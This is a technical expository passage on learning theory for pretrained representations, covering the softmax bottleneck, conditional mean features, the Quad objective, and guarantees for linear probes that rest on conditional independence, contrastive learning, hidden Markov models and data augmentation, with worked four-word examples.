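Theorem 4.1 applies to a classifier that uses the whole list of next-word probabilities, but researchers normally fit the classifier on the model's much shorter feature vector f(s). The softmax computes all the probabilities for a text s from the inner products of f(s) with the words' own vectors φ(w), called embeddings:

p(w|s) = exp(φ(w) · f(s)) / Σ exp(φ(u) · f(s)),

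where the sum runs over all words u. Let d be the length of these vectors and V the size of the vocabulary. V is usually much larger than d, so the output layer cannot represent every distribution over the vocabulary, a limit that *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) calls by its common name, the softmax bottleneck.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, describe the bottleneck with a matrix that has a row for each context and a column for each word. The matrix of the model's scores has rank at most d, because the model computes each row linearly from d features. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. If the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank above d + 1, no choice of features can match it in every context. Saunshi and colleagues therefore ask which properties of the true distribution such a model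 can still get right.

### The average embedding

Hold the word embeddings fixed and suppose that the network can choose any feature vector f for a text s. Its cross-entropy on that text is

L(f) = ln Σ exp(φ(u) · f) − Σ p\*(w|s) φ(w) · f.

The gradient with respect to f is

Σ p(w|s) φ(w) − Σ p\*(w|s) φ(w).

Both sums are averages of the word embeddings, the first weighted by the model's probabilities and the second by the true ones. L is convex, so it reaches its minimum where its gradient is zero, which means the two averages are equal. This is Proposition 2.2 of Saunshi and colleagues. They call the model's average the conditional mean features, a vector of d numbers, like f.

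The proposition can also be stated in terms of classifiers. If each word w is given the weight λ · φ(w), for any d-dimensional vector λ, then the weighted sum of the best model's probabilities equals the weighted sum of the true ones. These weight vectors form a d-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space, the span of the embeddings. The two sums may differ for weight vectors outside this subspace.

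The four-word example shows how wrong the model can be. Let d = 1, and let the embeddings be +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for "the" and "a". After a positive review, the true average embedding is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The feature that reproduces this average is f = 0.405, because the exponentials are then 1.5, 0.667, 1 and 1.

| After a positive review | good | bad | the | a | good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
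| True probabilities | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Best one-dimensional model | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

All four probabilities are wrong, but the difference that indicates the sentiment is exactly right. The KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.066 nats, and training f further cannot reduce it.

### An error that training cannot remove

The bound in Theorem 4.1 includes all of that divergence. With B = 5 and γ = 1, it limits the added loss to √(2 × 25 × 0.066) = 1.8, which is vacuous. Yet weights of +5 on "good" and −5 on "bad" still give scores of exactly ±1 and a hinge loss of zero.

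Let ε_d be the amount by which a model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest value that any features could achieve with the same word embeddings. The suboptimality ε in Theorem 4.1 is ε_d plus a fixed error due to the embeddings and their dimension. This fixed error keeps the bound's square-root term above zero even when ε_d is zero.

Theorem 4.2 removes the fixed error by narrowing the class of tasks. It calls a task (τ, B)-natural with respect to the embeddings if some weight vector in their span, with entries between −B and B, has a loss of at most τ on the true next-word probabilities. For such a task, the best linear classifier on the conditional mean features has

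loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε_d/γ).

The conditional mean features are enough because a weight vector in the span gives each word w the weight λ · φ(w). Its score is then the dot product of λ and the average embedding, a linear function of d numbers.

### A version of Pinsker's inequality for softmax models

The first two steps in the proof of Theorem 4.1 carry over. The third used Pinsker's inequality, but the KL divergence in that inequality includes the fixed error, so Saunshi and colleagues needed an inequality that involves only ε_d.

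Let v be a weight vector in the span of the embeddings, built from λ. The shift in score on text s is d(s) = v · (p(s) − p\*(s)). We then track how the cross-entropy changes as the features move from f to f − tλ.

1. Its slope at t = 0 is −d(s), because the gradient is the difference between the two average embeddings and its inner product with λ is d(s).
2. Its second derivative is the variance of the weight v(w) when the model draws the word w. The weights lie between −B and B, so the variance is at most B².
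3. The cross-entropy after the move is therefore at most L(f) − t d(s) + t²B²/2. Choosing t = d(s)/B² lowers it by at least d(s)²/(2B²).
4. No move can lower the cross-entropy by more than its excess over the best achievable value for that text and those embeddings. Hence d(s)² is at most 2B² times the excess.

Averaged over the corpus, the right-hand side is 2B²ε_d, which gives the third step in the proof of Theorem 4.2. The loss surface has limited curvature, so a point near the bottom can't have a steep slope, and the slope is the classifier's error. The constant is the same as before. If the embeddings spanned the whole V-dimensional space, the lowest achievable loss would be the entropy of text, and setting v to B times the sign of each error would recover the ordinary Pinsker inequality.

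Suppose training of the four-word model stops early, with f = 0.3 after positive reviews and −0.3 after negative ones. The model's average embedding is then ±0.149 instead of the true ±0.2. Weights of ±5 produce scores of ±0.74 and a hinge loss of 0.26. The cross-entropy is 0.0027 nats above its minimum for these embeddings, so Theorem 4.2 gives a bound of 0.37 for γ = 1. Theorem 4.1 gives a bound of 1.9 for the same model.

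### How large the fixed error is

For real models, the benefit of Theorem 4.2 depends on how much of ε is fixed. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) estimates this from the Pythia models. When a context occurs many times in the training data, one can count how often each token follows it. An unrestricted model would minimise its training loss by predicting exactly these frequencies, so Izzo used them as the target.

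To isolate the effect of dimension, Izzo removed the transformer and fitted a free vector to each of about 84,000 contexts, along with a free set of word vectors. Each vector had 2,560 dimensions, the same as the features of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The free vectors matched the frequencies far better than any trained Pythia model did, including larger ones, so at least on these contexts, 2,560 dimensions allow a much better fit than the trained models achieve.

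Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training, and Izzo leaves open whether a low-dimensional fit would work as well on many more contexts than the 84,000 tested. The word vectors in the test had to suit only those contexts, so the fixed error could be larger for a trained model's actual embeddings. But if the result holds up, better features could remove most of a model's excess loss. Then ε_d would be nearly as large as ε, and Theorem 4.2 would improve the logic of the bound much more than its numerical value.

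The bottleneck might also raise ε_d by making good features harder to find. In training, the error signal for each prediction is the vector of model probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the actual next token. Only the part of this error vector in the span of the embeddings reaches the features. Godey and Artzi found that the part outside the span had 95–99% of the error vector's length in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3.

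Despite that figure, the surviving part still has roughly 10–30% of the original length, because it is at right angles to the lost part and their lengths do not simply add. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, a random direction would keep about 12% of its length. The observed next token is also a single draw from a spread-out distribution, so much of the error signal is sampling noise, and the figure does not show that 95% of a model's mistakes about the true probabilities lie outside the span.

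Godey and Artzi's training experiments are better evidence that a low-rank output layer hurts performance. They trained eight transformers of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. A higher rank always gave a lower loss. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model had after about 11 billion. Even increasing the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average downstream score by 0.55 points.

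Those models differ both in what they can represent and in how easily they train. To separate these two effects, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats a single token. They proved that two dimensions are enough to predict it almost perfectly. A transformer with 576 dimensions learned the language when the vocabulary was small, but failed with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens at every learning rate they tried. So the existence of suitable features doesn't guarantee a small ε_d.

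### Tasks that the embeddings can express

Naturalness depends only on the task and the language in Theorem 4.1, but in Theorem 4.2 it also depends on the word embeddings the model has learned, because words with similar embeddings must receive similar weights. That works for "good" and "excellent", but a sentiment classifier has to treat "good" and "bad" differently. If the one-dimensional model gave both words an embedding of +1, the average embedding would be 0.4 after every review. No linear classifier using that average could have a hinge loss below 1, even though the task is (0, 5)-natural in the original sense.

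The conditional mean features, which use GPT-2's embeddings, gave 83.3% accuracy on SST and 84.6% on AG News, about 16 and 26 points more than the random projections of the probability vector. Both are linear functions of GPT-2's next-word probabilities and differ only in which 768 combinations they keep, so the embeddings evidently span directions that matter for sentiment and topic. Still, the conditional mean features did only slightly better than the short lists of hand-picked word probabilities.

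A low cross-entropy does not guarantee that the embeddings have this property. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two softmax models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear transformation even approximately maps one model's features to the other's. Such a transformation must exist if the models' probabilities are exactly equal and their vectors span the whole d-dimensional space.

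Their construction places four words at the corners of a square. Suppose each text has one nearly certain next word, and the text's features point towards that word's corner. In one model, "good" and "great" are at neighbouring corners and "bad" and "awful" are at the other two, so a straight line separates positive texts from negative ones. In a second model, "good" is opposite "great" and "bad" is opposite "awful", so no line separates positive from negative texts in either the features or the conditional means. If the features have length 1 and the embeddings length 10, the two models' predictions differ by only about 0.0005 nats.

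Nielsen and colleagues also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 can classify about equally well with dissimilar features, so the effect also occurs outside constructed cases. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar features. Ordinary training probably does not arrange words arbitrarily. In the analysis of *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), the word embeddings come from the singular vectors of a matrix computed from the training data. In its small illustrative dataset, words for animals clustered together, as did words for plants. This makes naturalness with respect to the embeddings plausible, but the value of the loss doesn't imply it, so it has to come from how models train and the text they train on.

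### From conditional means to ordinary features

Theorem 4.2 covers the conditional mean features, but practitioners use f. Saunshi and colleagues connect the two through the log-partition function, ln Σ exp(φ(u) · f), which is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The conditional mean features are the model's average embedding, which is the gradient of this function with respect to f.

Their Assumption 4.1 is that this function is quadratic in f, of the form ½ f · Af + b · f + c. The slope of a quadratic is linear, which gives Lemma 4.3:

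conditional mean features = Af + b.

Any linear classifier on the conditional mean features is then also a linear classifier on f, with different weights and an offset. So the guarantee of Theorem 4.2 also applies to f.

The assumption would be nearly right if the embeddings of a large vocabulary were spread out like draws from a normal distribution, with A as their covariance matrix and b as their mean. The assumption can't hold exactly for every f, because an average of embeddings stays within the region they enclose, while Af + b grows without limit. In the one-dimensional example, the average embedding is tanh(f/2). At f = 0.4 this is 0.197, close to the linear value of 0.2, but at f = 4 it is 0.96, while the linear value is 2.

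On GPT-2, Saunshi and colleagues found that the approximation left residuals of 0.28 on SST, 0.39 on AG News and 0.18 on IMDb, where an exact relation would leave zero. Lemma 4.3 therefore only roughly describes the features people use.

With GPT-2, a classifier on f reached 87.5% on SST and 90.7% on AG News, 4.2 and 6.1 points higher than one on the conditional mean features. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that f should be at least as good. But if the linear relation held and A were invertible, each set of features would determine the other and the best classifiers would be equally good. GPT-2's features evidently contain useful information that a linear classifier can't get from the conditional means, and the guarantee covers the weaker conditional mean features. Saunshi and colleagues don't explain the difference. For a model they trained on Amazon reviews, the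 conditional mean features did slightly better than f on SST, with 89.7% against 89.4%.

One possible reason is that a linear classifier on f can use ratios of probabilities. In a softmax model, the logarithm of p(good|s)/p(bad|s) is f(s) · (φ(good) − φ(bad)), which is linear in f. A linear classifier on the conditional means can use only differences between probabilities, and these are tiny when most of the probability goes to words like "The". In the four-word example, adding the prompt raises the difference after a positive review from 0.2 to 0.4 but leaves the true log-ratio at ln 3 = 1.10. If indicative words are rare but their ratios are reliable, f has an advantage that no theorem about linear functions of probabilities will account for.

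### The Quad objective

Saunshi and colleagues also designed a pretraining loss whose features have a guarantee without the log-partition assumption. The loss, called Quad, replaces the log-partition function with half the sum of the squared scores:

Quad loss = average of [ −φ(w) · f(s) + ½ Σ (φ(u) · f(s))² ],

where w is the observed next word and the sum runs over the vocabulary. To see what it does, let z(s) be the vector of all V scores. Averaged over the next word, the loss on text s is

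−p\*(s) · z(s) + ½|z(s)|² = ½|z(s) − p\*(s)|² − ½|p\*(s)|².

The last term doesn't depend on the model. Quad therefore fits the scores to the true probabilities by least squares, even though each training example contains only one sampled word. The scores always lie in the span of the embeddings, so the best ones are the projection of p\*(s) onto that span.

Finding the best embeddings is then a form of principal component analysis. Saunshi and colleagues use what they call the substitutability matrix, which has a row and a column for every word. The entry for two words is the product of their next-word probabilities, averaged over texts. It is large when both words are likely to follow the same texts, so one could often replace the other. The best embeddings span the d eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues, and the best f(s) is a linear function of p\*(s). *Geometry of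 Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* later gives an analogous closed form for ordinary next-token training.

If v lies in the span, the score v · z(s) is linear in f(s), so a bound on this classifier's loss is also a guarantee for f. When a model's Quad loss is ε above the best value for its embeddings, the mean squared distance between its scores and the ideal ones is 2ε. The classifier's loss is then at most τ + |v|√(2ε/γ), where |v| is the Euclidean length of v.

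The four-word example shows the weakness of the method. Its substitutability matrix has two non-zero eigenvalues. The larger, 0.28, corresponds to the average next-word distribution, and the smaller, 0.02, to the contrast between "good" and "bad". With d = 1, the optimal Quad model keeps only the first and so loses the sentiment. With the prompt, the eigenvalues are 0.34 and 0.08, so the contrast is stronger but still has the smaller eigenvalue.

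Quad's features were useful in practice but clearly worse than those from cross-entropy. When Saunshi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on IMDb reviews, Quad features gave 77.3% accuracy on SST and cross-entropy features gave 82.1%. With Amazon reviews as the training text, Quad rose only to 79.2%, while cross-entropy rose to 89.4%. Squared error may be part of the problem, because it gives little weight to rare words. Predicting 0.0002 for a word whose true probability is 0.0001 adds almost nothing to the squared error, but it doubles the word's odds against its alternatives. For a word like "flawed", those odds may identify a negative review.

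## Guarantees that assume the label explains what two parts of the data share

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a linear classifier on the true next-word probabilities can solve it, but they give only an informal argument that real tasks are natural. Other researchers start with an assumption about how the data arise and use it to prove that a linear classifier on the pretrained features will work. They usually assume conditional independence, which means that once you know an input's class, knowing one part of the input doesn't help you predict another part.

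### From conditional independence to a linear classifier

*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) studies pretext tasks in which a model predicts one part of an input, X₂, from the rest, X₁. For example, a model might predict the background colour of a landscape photo from a version without colour. If you know that the photo shows a desert, the rest of the picture adds little to your guess about the colour.

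With squared error, unlimited unlabelled data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction is the conditional mean of X₂. Call it ψ(x₁). Then

ψ(x₁) = E[X₂ | x₁]

= Σ P(y | x₁) E[X₂ | x₁, y]

= Σ P(y | x₁) E[X₂ | y],

where the sums run over the k classes y. The second line averages over the classes, and the third uses conditional independence to drop x₁. The best prediction is therefore a weighted average of k fixed vectors, the class means of X₂, and the weights are the class probabilities. If the class means are linearly independent, a linear map turns the prediction back into the probabilities. A linear probe on ψ can then do as well as any classifier that sees X₁, however complicated the relation between X₁ and the class.

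Next-word prediction fits this scheme if X₁ is the text so far and X₂ is a vector with a 1 for the next word and a 0 for every other. The conditional mean is then the list of next-word probabilities. In the four-word example, "good" has probability 0.3 after a positive review and 0.1 after a negative one, and "bad" has the reverse. Suppose the next word depends only on the label, and a lukewarm review is positive with probability 0.75. The probability of "good" is then 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25, and that of "bad" is 0.15. Weights of 5 on "good" and −5 on "bad" give a score of 0.5, which is 0.75 − 0.25. For a review that is positive with probability p, the same weights give 2p − 1. Conditional independence therefore makes the task natural if few reviews are ambiguous, and the distance between the class means determines how large the weights must be.

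The argument fails when the classes have equal means. Suppose X₂ is the brightness of the sky, which is always 0.5 in one class and either 0 or 1, with equal probability, in the other. Brightness determines the class, but the best prediction is 0.5 for every photo, so the features contain nothing about the class. Predicting (X₂ − 0.5)² would work, because its class means are 0 and 0.25, and Lee and colleagues also analyze predicting a function of X₂. With three classes, the argument can fail even if all the means differ. If the means are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a photo certain to belong to the class with mean 0.5 gets the same prediction as one equally likely to belong to either of the other two.

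### Labels and approximate independence

Under exact conditional independence, the probe needs few labels because ψ varies in only k directions, however many entries X₂ has. Lee and colleagues show that linear regression on n labelled examples has an expected squared error within about kσ²/n of the best possible, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ² measures the noise in the labels. Without pretraining, the number of labels needed would grow with the complexity of the whole network.

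Their main theorem allows the independence to be approximate. If X₂ has d entries, the excess error is at most of order

σ²d/n + ε_CI²/β² + ε_pre²/β².

ε_CI² is the mean squared distance between the best prediction of X₂ from X₁ and a prediction that uses X₁ only to work out the class probabilities, then averages the class means with those probabilities as weights. It is zero under exact conditional independence. ε_pre² is the mean squared distance between the trained network's prediction and the best one. β is small when X₂ is only weakly related to the class, so dividing by β² has much the same effect as multiplying by B² in Theorem 4.1. More labels reduce only the first term, because the features are frozen. In simulations with Gaussian clusters, the error grew linearly with both k and ε_CI.

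### Contrastive learning with latent classes

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, had earlier made a similar assumption about contrastive learning. In their model, a positive pair consists of two independent examples, x and x⁺, from one randomly chosen latent class. A negative example x⁻ comes from a second randomly chosen class. Training minimises the average hinge or logistic loss of the score

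f(x) · (f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)).

Now replace f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) by the average features of their classes. By Jensen's inequality, averaging inside a convex loss can only lower it. The result is the loss of a linear classifier whose weight vector is the difference between two class means. If both draws happened to pick the same class, this difference is zero and the hinge loss is 1. Let π be the probability of such a collision. Then

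contrastive loss ≥ (1 − π) × classification loss + π,

and so

classification loss ≤ (contrastive loss − π) / (1 − π).

The classification loss here is an average over random pairs of different latent classes. With ten equally common classes, π is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.3 guarantees an average hinge loss of at most 0.22. For a network trained on finite data, the full theorem adds a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

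The contrastive loss may not get close to π, however. In a collision, training pushes apart two examples of the same class, and the loss rises above 1 if the features vary within the class. Arora and colleagues bound this excess by a constant c times s(f), a measure of the variation within classes. Apart from the finite-data term, this gives

classification loss ≤ contrastive loss without collisions + c × π/(1 − π) × s(f).

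The factor π/(1 − π) is 1 for two equally common classes and about 0.01 for a hundred.

Variation within classes can lead training to reject good features. Arora and colleagues give examples similar to the following one. Suppose the network can represent only two feature maps. One sends every input to the origin and has a contrastive loss of 1. The other sends half of the first class to (1, 2) and half to (1, −2), and half of the second class to (−1, 2) and half to (−1, −2). Its first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but its second coordinate raises the contrastive loss to 2.25, so training picks the first map, which cannot separate the classes at all.

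Using more negatives per example makes collisions more common. If all classes are equally common and there are many more classes than the k negatives, the factor in front of s(f) is roughly k divided by the number of classes. In experiments on images and text, extra negatives stopped helping after a point.

Arora and colleagues used the labels to draw positive pairs from the same class, so those experiments satisfied the main assumption by construction. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, a classifier built from the class means of the contrastive features had 92.0% accuracy on random pairs of classes, compared with 95.9% for the same kind of classifier on features trained with labels. On all 100 classes at once, the contrastive features gave only 36.9% with a trained linear classifier, while the supervised features gave 69.9% with class means alone. The simplest version of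 the theorem bounds average performance on pairs of classes, which is a much easier task than classifying all 100.

### Redundant views

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, allow the two parts of an input to share information unrelated to the label. They assume instead that the parts are redundant, meaning that either part alone predicts the label nearly as well as both together. Let ε₁ be the mean squared difference between the best prediction of the label from X₁ and the best prediction from both parts, and let ε₂ be the same quantity for X₂.

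Consider a roundabout way to predict the label from X₁. For each possible X₂, take the best prediction of the label from X₂, and then average these predictions according to how likely each X₂ is given x₁. Tosh and colleagues prove that the mean squared distance between this average and the best prediction from both parts is at most

(√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

To see why, let b be the best prediction from both parts. The prediction from X₂ has a root-mean-square distance of √ε₂ from b, and averaging that prediction and b over X₂ given x₁ cannot increase the distance between them. The average of b given x₁ is the best prediction from X₁, which is √ε₁ from b. Adding the two distances and squaring the sum gives the bound. If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01, the error is at most 0.04.

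Contrastive learning makes this roundabout prediction available to a linear probe. A network trained to distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones learns the ratio

g(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁) p(x₂)),

which is how much more often a pair occurs than it would if the parts were independent. Following their earlier paper, *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (2020), Tosh and colleagues choose random examples of X₂ as landmarks and use the ratio between x₁ and each landmark as a feature. If each ratio gets a weight proportional to the landmark's own best prediction of the label, the weighted sum approaches the roundabout prediction as the number of landmarks grows.

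This condition allows two halves of a photo to share lighting and background, but shared information may increase the number of features required. In an extreme case, each half reveals which of N equally common photos it came from. The ratio is then N for a true pair and 0 for any other. Its variance is about N, and the theorem requires more landmarks than photos. If the halves are independent given a hidden variable with s possible values, s features are enough.

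Imperfect training can also make the error bound much larger. When features are trained directly, as they are in practice, the bound multiplies the excess contrastive loss by (1 + g_max)⁴, where g_max is the largest value of the ratio. If either half of a photo is enough to identify which of ten equally common classes it belongs to, and the halves share no other information, g_max is 10 and the factor is 14,641.

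Redundancy can be poor even when conditional independence holds, so it is not a weaker assumption in every respect. Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each part of the input independently indicates the right one 80% of the time. Conditional independence holds exactly, so the argument of Lee and colleagues applies in full. But the two parts together predict the label much better than either does alone, so ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.17. The redundancy bound is then 0.68, which is worse than the error of 0.53 from always predicting zero.

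### Text from a hidden Markov model

Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, derive a linear classifier by assuming that a hidden Markov model generates the text. The text passes through a sequence of hidden states, each of which depends only on the one before it and produces a word according to its own probabilities. A linear function of the initial state's probabilities, given the whole text, determines the label. Wei and colleagues also assume that the pretrained language model predicts the exact probabilities of masked words.

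Place a mask in front of the text. The model's probabilities for the masked word are

W × (probabilities of the hidden state at the mask),

where each column of the matrix W lists the word probabilities of one state. This is the equation of Lee and colleagues again, with hidden states in place of classes. If the columns are linearly independent, a linear map recovers the state probabilities from the word probabilities, and a linear classifier can compute the label.

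Linear independence requires at least as many words as states, and Wei and colleagues expect realistic models of language to have more states than words. Linear independence also does not guarantee small weights. If two states produce "good" with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 and "bad" otherwise, giving the states scores of 1 and −1 requires weights of 50 on "good" and −50 on "bad", so B in Theorem 4.1 would be 50.

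With too many states, the word probabilities may not determine the label. Suppose three states produce "good" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and "bad" otherwise, and the label is positive if the first state is more likely than the second. One text has state probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and another has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Their labels differ, but "good" has probability 0.58 after both texts, so no classifier that uses only the word probabilities can tell them apart.

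Prompt tuning can help here by putting a trainable vector in front of the text and fitting it together with the classifier, while the pretrained model stays frozen. In the hidden Markov model, the vector acts like an invented word that only certain states can produce, so it can rule out states that don't matter to the task. If we ignore the transitions between states, ruling out the third state changes the probability of "good" to 0.79 for the first text and 0.63 for the second, and a threshold of 0.7 then separates the labels.

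With a prompt, only the columns of W for the relevant states need to be linearly independent. A technical condition also requires these states to be exactly the ones reachable in one step from some set of states. The prompt helps here by removing information that would otherwise be mixed up with the answer, whereas in the analysis of Saunshi and colleagues it helps by making indicative words more probable.

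Wei and colleagues also study a version in which a text has a lasting memory, for example of its subject, location and sentiment, as well as a changing grammatical state. The label depends on one item in the memory. A noun such as "pasture" reveals a lot about where a text is set, but the word "the" reveals almost nothing. A classifier with an attention mechanism can pick out the informative positions, so W needs to satisfy the independence condition only at those positions.

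To test these results, they trained a small masked language model on artificial text with a vocabulary of ten symbols and between 4 and 30 hidden states. Prompt tuning did better than a linear classifier alone for every number of hidden states, and its advantage was largest when there were more states than symbols. When the process generating the text had a lasting memory and the classifier used attention, accuracy was close to 100%. These results suggest that the theory's conclusions hold even when pretraining is imperfect, but the experiments can't show whether real text has this kind of hidden structure.

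The linear classifiers of Wei and colleagues use word probabilities, whereas practitioners use the model's internal features. According to *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), those features are approximately linear in the logarithms of the probabilities of hidden concepts, under certain conditions on how concepts produce text. This is consistent with softmax models, where the log-ratio of two word probabilities is linear in the features. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) analyses a similar model to find when next-word prediction can identify the concepts. One condition is that the concepts' probabilities change only slowly across some of the words.

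### Separate terms for unlabelled and labelled data

In *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) compare pretraining with training on the labelled data alone. A bound on the probe's loss doesn't by itself show that pretraining does better. They assume that a hidden variable z links the input x to the label, and that x and the label are independent given z. Pretraining fits a model of x and z to m unlabelled examples by maximum likelihood, and a second step fits a predictor to n labelled examples.

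Let C_pre be the complexity of the class of pretraining models, C_task that of the predictors given z, and C_both that of the two combined. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error is at most

κ√(C_pre/m) + √(C_task/n)

with pretraining, compared with a standard bound of √(C_both/n) without it. Pretraining improves the bound when unlabelled data are plentiful and most of the complexity lies in the path from x to z.

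The factor κ measures how informative the unlabelled data are about z. Suppose x has a standard normal distribution and z = Ax for an unknown matrix A. The inputs have the same distribution whatever A is, so no amount of unlabelled data can help to find A. Ge and colleagues rule out such cases with an informativeness condition, which requires the error in a model's joint distribution over x and z to be at most κ times the error in its distribution over the observed data. The condition ignores differences that the second step can undo, such as swapping the names of two clusters.

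When the data form K Gaussian clusters in d dimensions and the label depends on the cluster, the bound becomes √(dK/m) + √(K/n). With d = 100, K = 10, m = 1,000,000 unlabelled examples and n = 1,000 labelled ones, the two terms are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. With labelled data alone, the corresponding value is √(dK/n) = 1. But the theorem also requires the cluster centres to be at least 100√(d ln K) apart. In this example that is about 1,500 standard deviations, whereas a typical point is about 10 standard deviations from its own centre.

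The constants can be large too. For linear regression on a few hidden factors, Ge and colleagues' sharper bound has a pretraining term proportional to d/m. Its coefficient includes the factor (D² + 1)⁶(D⁴ + 1/σ⁴), where D limits the size of the parameters and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix linking the hidden factors to the inputs. With D = 2 and σ = 1, this expression is about 266,000.

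Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, show that such factors are partly a product of the proof. They calculate the limiting distribution of the error as m and n grow in a fixed ratio, for pretraining followed by linear regression. In the limit, n times the excess error is the sum of two terms, one from fitting the regression with perfect features and one from pretraining, which is proportional to n/m. This gives an exact threshold for m/n above which pretraining beats using the labelled data alone. This precision depends on assuming that the true relationship is exactly linear in the ideal features.

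Both analyses also assume that the labelled and unlabelled examples are independent, so neither covers a probe trained on the pretraining images.

The rate at which the unlabelled term shrinks depends heavily on the assumptions. *Bringing Generative Learning to Representation Learning* (2025) proves a classification bound whose labelled term falls as one over the square root of the number of examples in the smallest class. Its unlabelled term falls no faster than m^(−1/(2d+4)), where m is the number of unlabelled examples and d is the dimension. In ten dimensions, halving that term would take about 17 million times as much unlabelled data.

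### What the class leaves unexplained

Bansal and colleagues object to the conditional independence assumption because two parts of an image often share much that its class does not explain. If the left half of a dog photo shows wet sand and low sun, the right half probably does too, but the label "dog" does not predict either one. Lee and colleagues agree that exact conditional independence is rare, so they add a latent variable for whatever else the two parts share and count only the remaining dependence in ε_CI.

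Suppose positive reviews in the four-word example come in two styles, and the text reveals the style. The next word is "good" with probability 0.4 and "the" with probability 0.3 after the first style, and 0.2 and 0.5 after the second. The text and the next word now share information that the label does not explain. Weights of 5 on "good" and −5 on "bad" give positive reviews a score of 1.5 in the first style and 0.5 in the second, instead of 1. But weights of −8 on "bad" and 2 on each of the other words give exactly 1 for both styles and −1 for negative reviews. Conditional independence holds again once the latent variable includes the style, and the argument then works because the next-word distributions for the two positive styles and for negative reviews are linearly independent.

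If an extra latent variable takes s values, the vector X₂ must have at least ks entries, and the number of labels required grows in proportion to ks instead of k. With ten classes and a thousand combinations of light, background and pose, ks is 10,000. Some kinds of data need far fewer labels. In a topic model, for example, each document has its own mixture of k topics, and its words are drawn independently given that mixture. Although there are infinitely many possible mixtures, Lee and colleagues show that a number of labels proportional to k is enough.

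They also tried a pretext task on real images without enforcing conditional independence. Using American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, they trained a network to fill in the center of each picture, which contains the face, from the border around it. A linear model on the resulting features predicted the year of the portrait better than a linear model or a standard ResNet-18 trained directly on the border. This is good evidence that pretext tasks can help when the assumption fails, but it does not show that ε_CI is small for portraits, since the features might be useful for another reason.

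For contrastive learning, the usual reply is to make the latent classes finer. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) argues that conditional independence is plausible if a latent class is, for example, a specific type of car. But two crops of one photograph still have more in common than two different photographs of the same model of car. Finer classes also change what the guarantee of Arora and colleagues covers. It applies to tasks that distinguish latent classes from one another, but a task like telling cars from dogs merges many of them.

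Dropping the assumption altogether doesn't solve the problem either. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) replaces it with the much weaker condition that positive pairs nearly always have the same label. The resulting bound contains a variance term that this condition does not limit, so the bound no longer guarantees good classification. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) points to PAC-Bayes bounds on the contrastive loss that don't require the two members of a pair to be independent, but these address only how well the pretext loss carries over to new data.

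*A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Lin and Mei, 2025) replaces this condition with the requirement that the features keep nearly all of the information in one view that is relevant to the other. Performance on the downstream task then depends on how much of that information the features lose and on the error that altering the images introduces.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, assume that two views are independent given the original image instead of given its class. This is always true when a program makes each view by altering the image independently at random, so the guarantee depends on the task instead. For an idealised contrastive objective with r features, they prove that training keeps the r functions of an image that are most stable between views. These features retain what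 a task needs to the extent that its class probabilities are a linear combination of those functions. If the alterations change colours, the features might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose the colour of their hair.

For two equally common classes, let R be the part of the task that the features capture, from 0 to 1. A classifier that picks the nearer class average, calculated from n labelled examples per class, has an expected error of at most

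1 − R + (r − R)/n + (1 − R)/(1 − R + 2nR).

With R = 0.95, ten features and 100 labels per class, the bound is 14%. With 128 features that capture just as much of the task, it takes nearly 300 labels per class to bring the bound below 50%, the error rate of guessing.

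## Guarantees that rest on data augmentation

Two crops of one photograph usually have much more in common than their class. Augmentation, the random alteration of training images by cropping, recolouring and so on, also links different photographs, because a crop of one dog may look almost the same as a crop of another. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory on chains of such links, without assuming conditional independence. Two French bulldogs may look quite different, yet a series of intermediate bulldogs can connect them, each sharing possible crops with the next, even if the intermediate dogs are not in the training set. If such chains rarely lead from one class to another, giving crops of the same photo similar features also makes features more similar within each class.

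### A graph with six nodes

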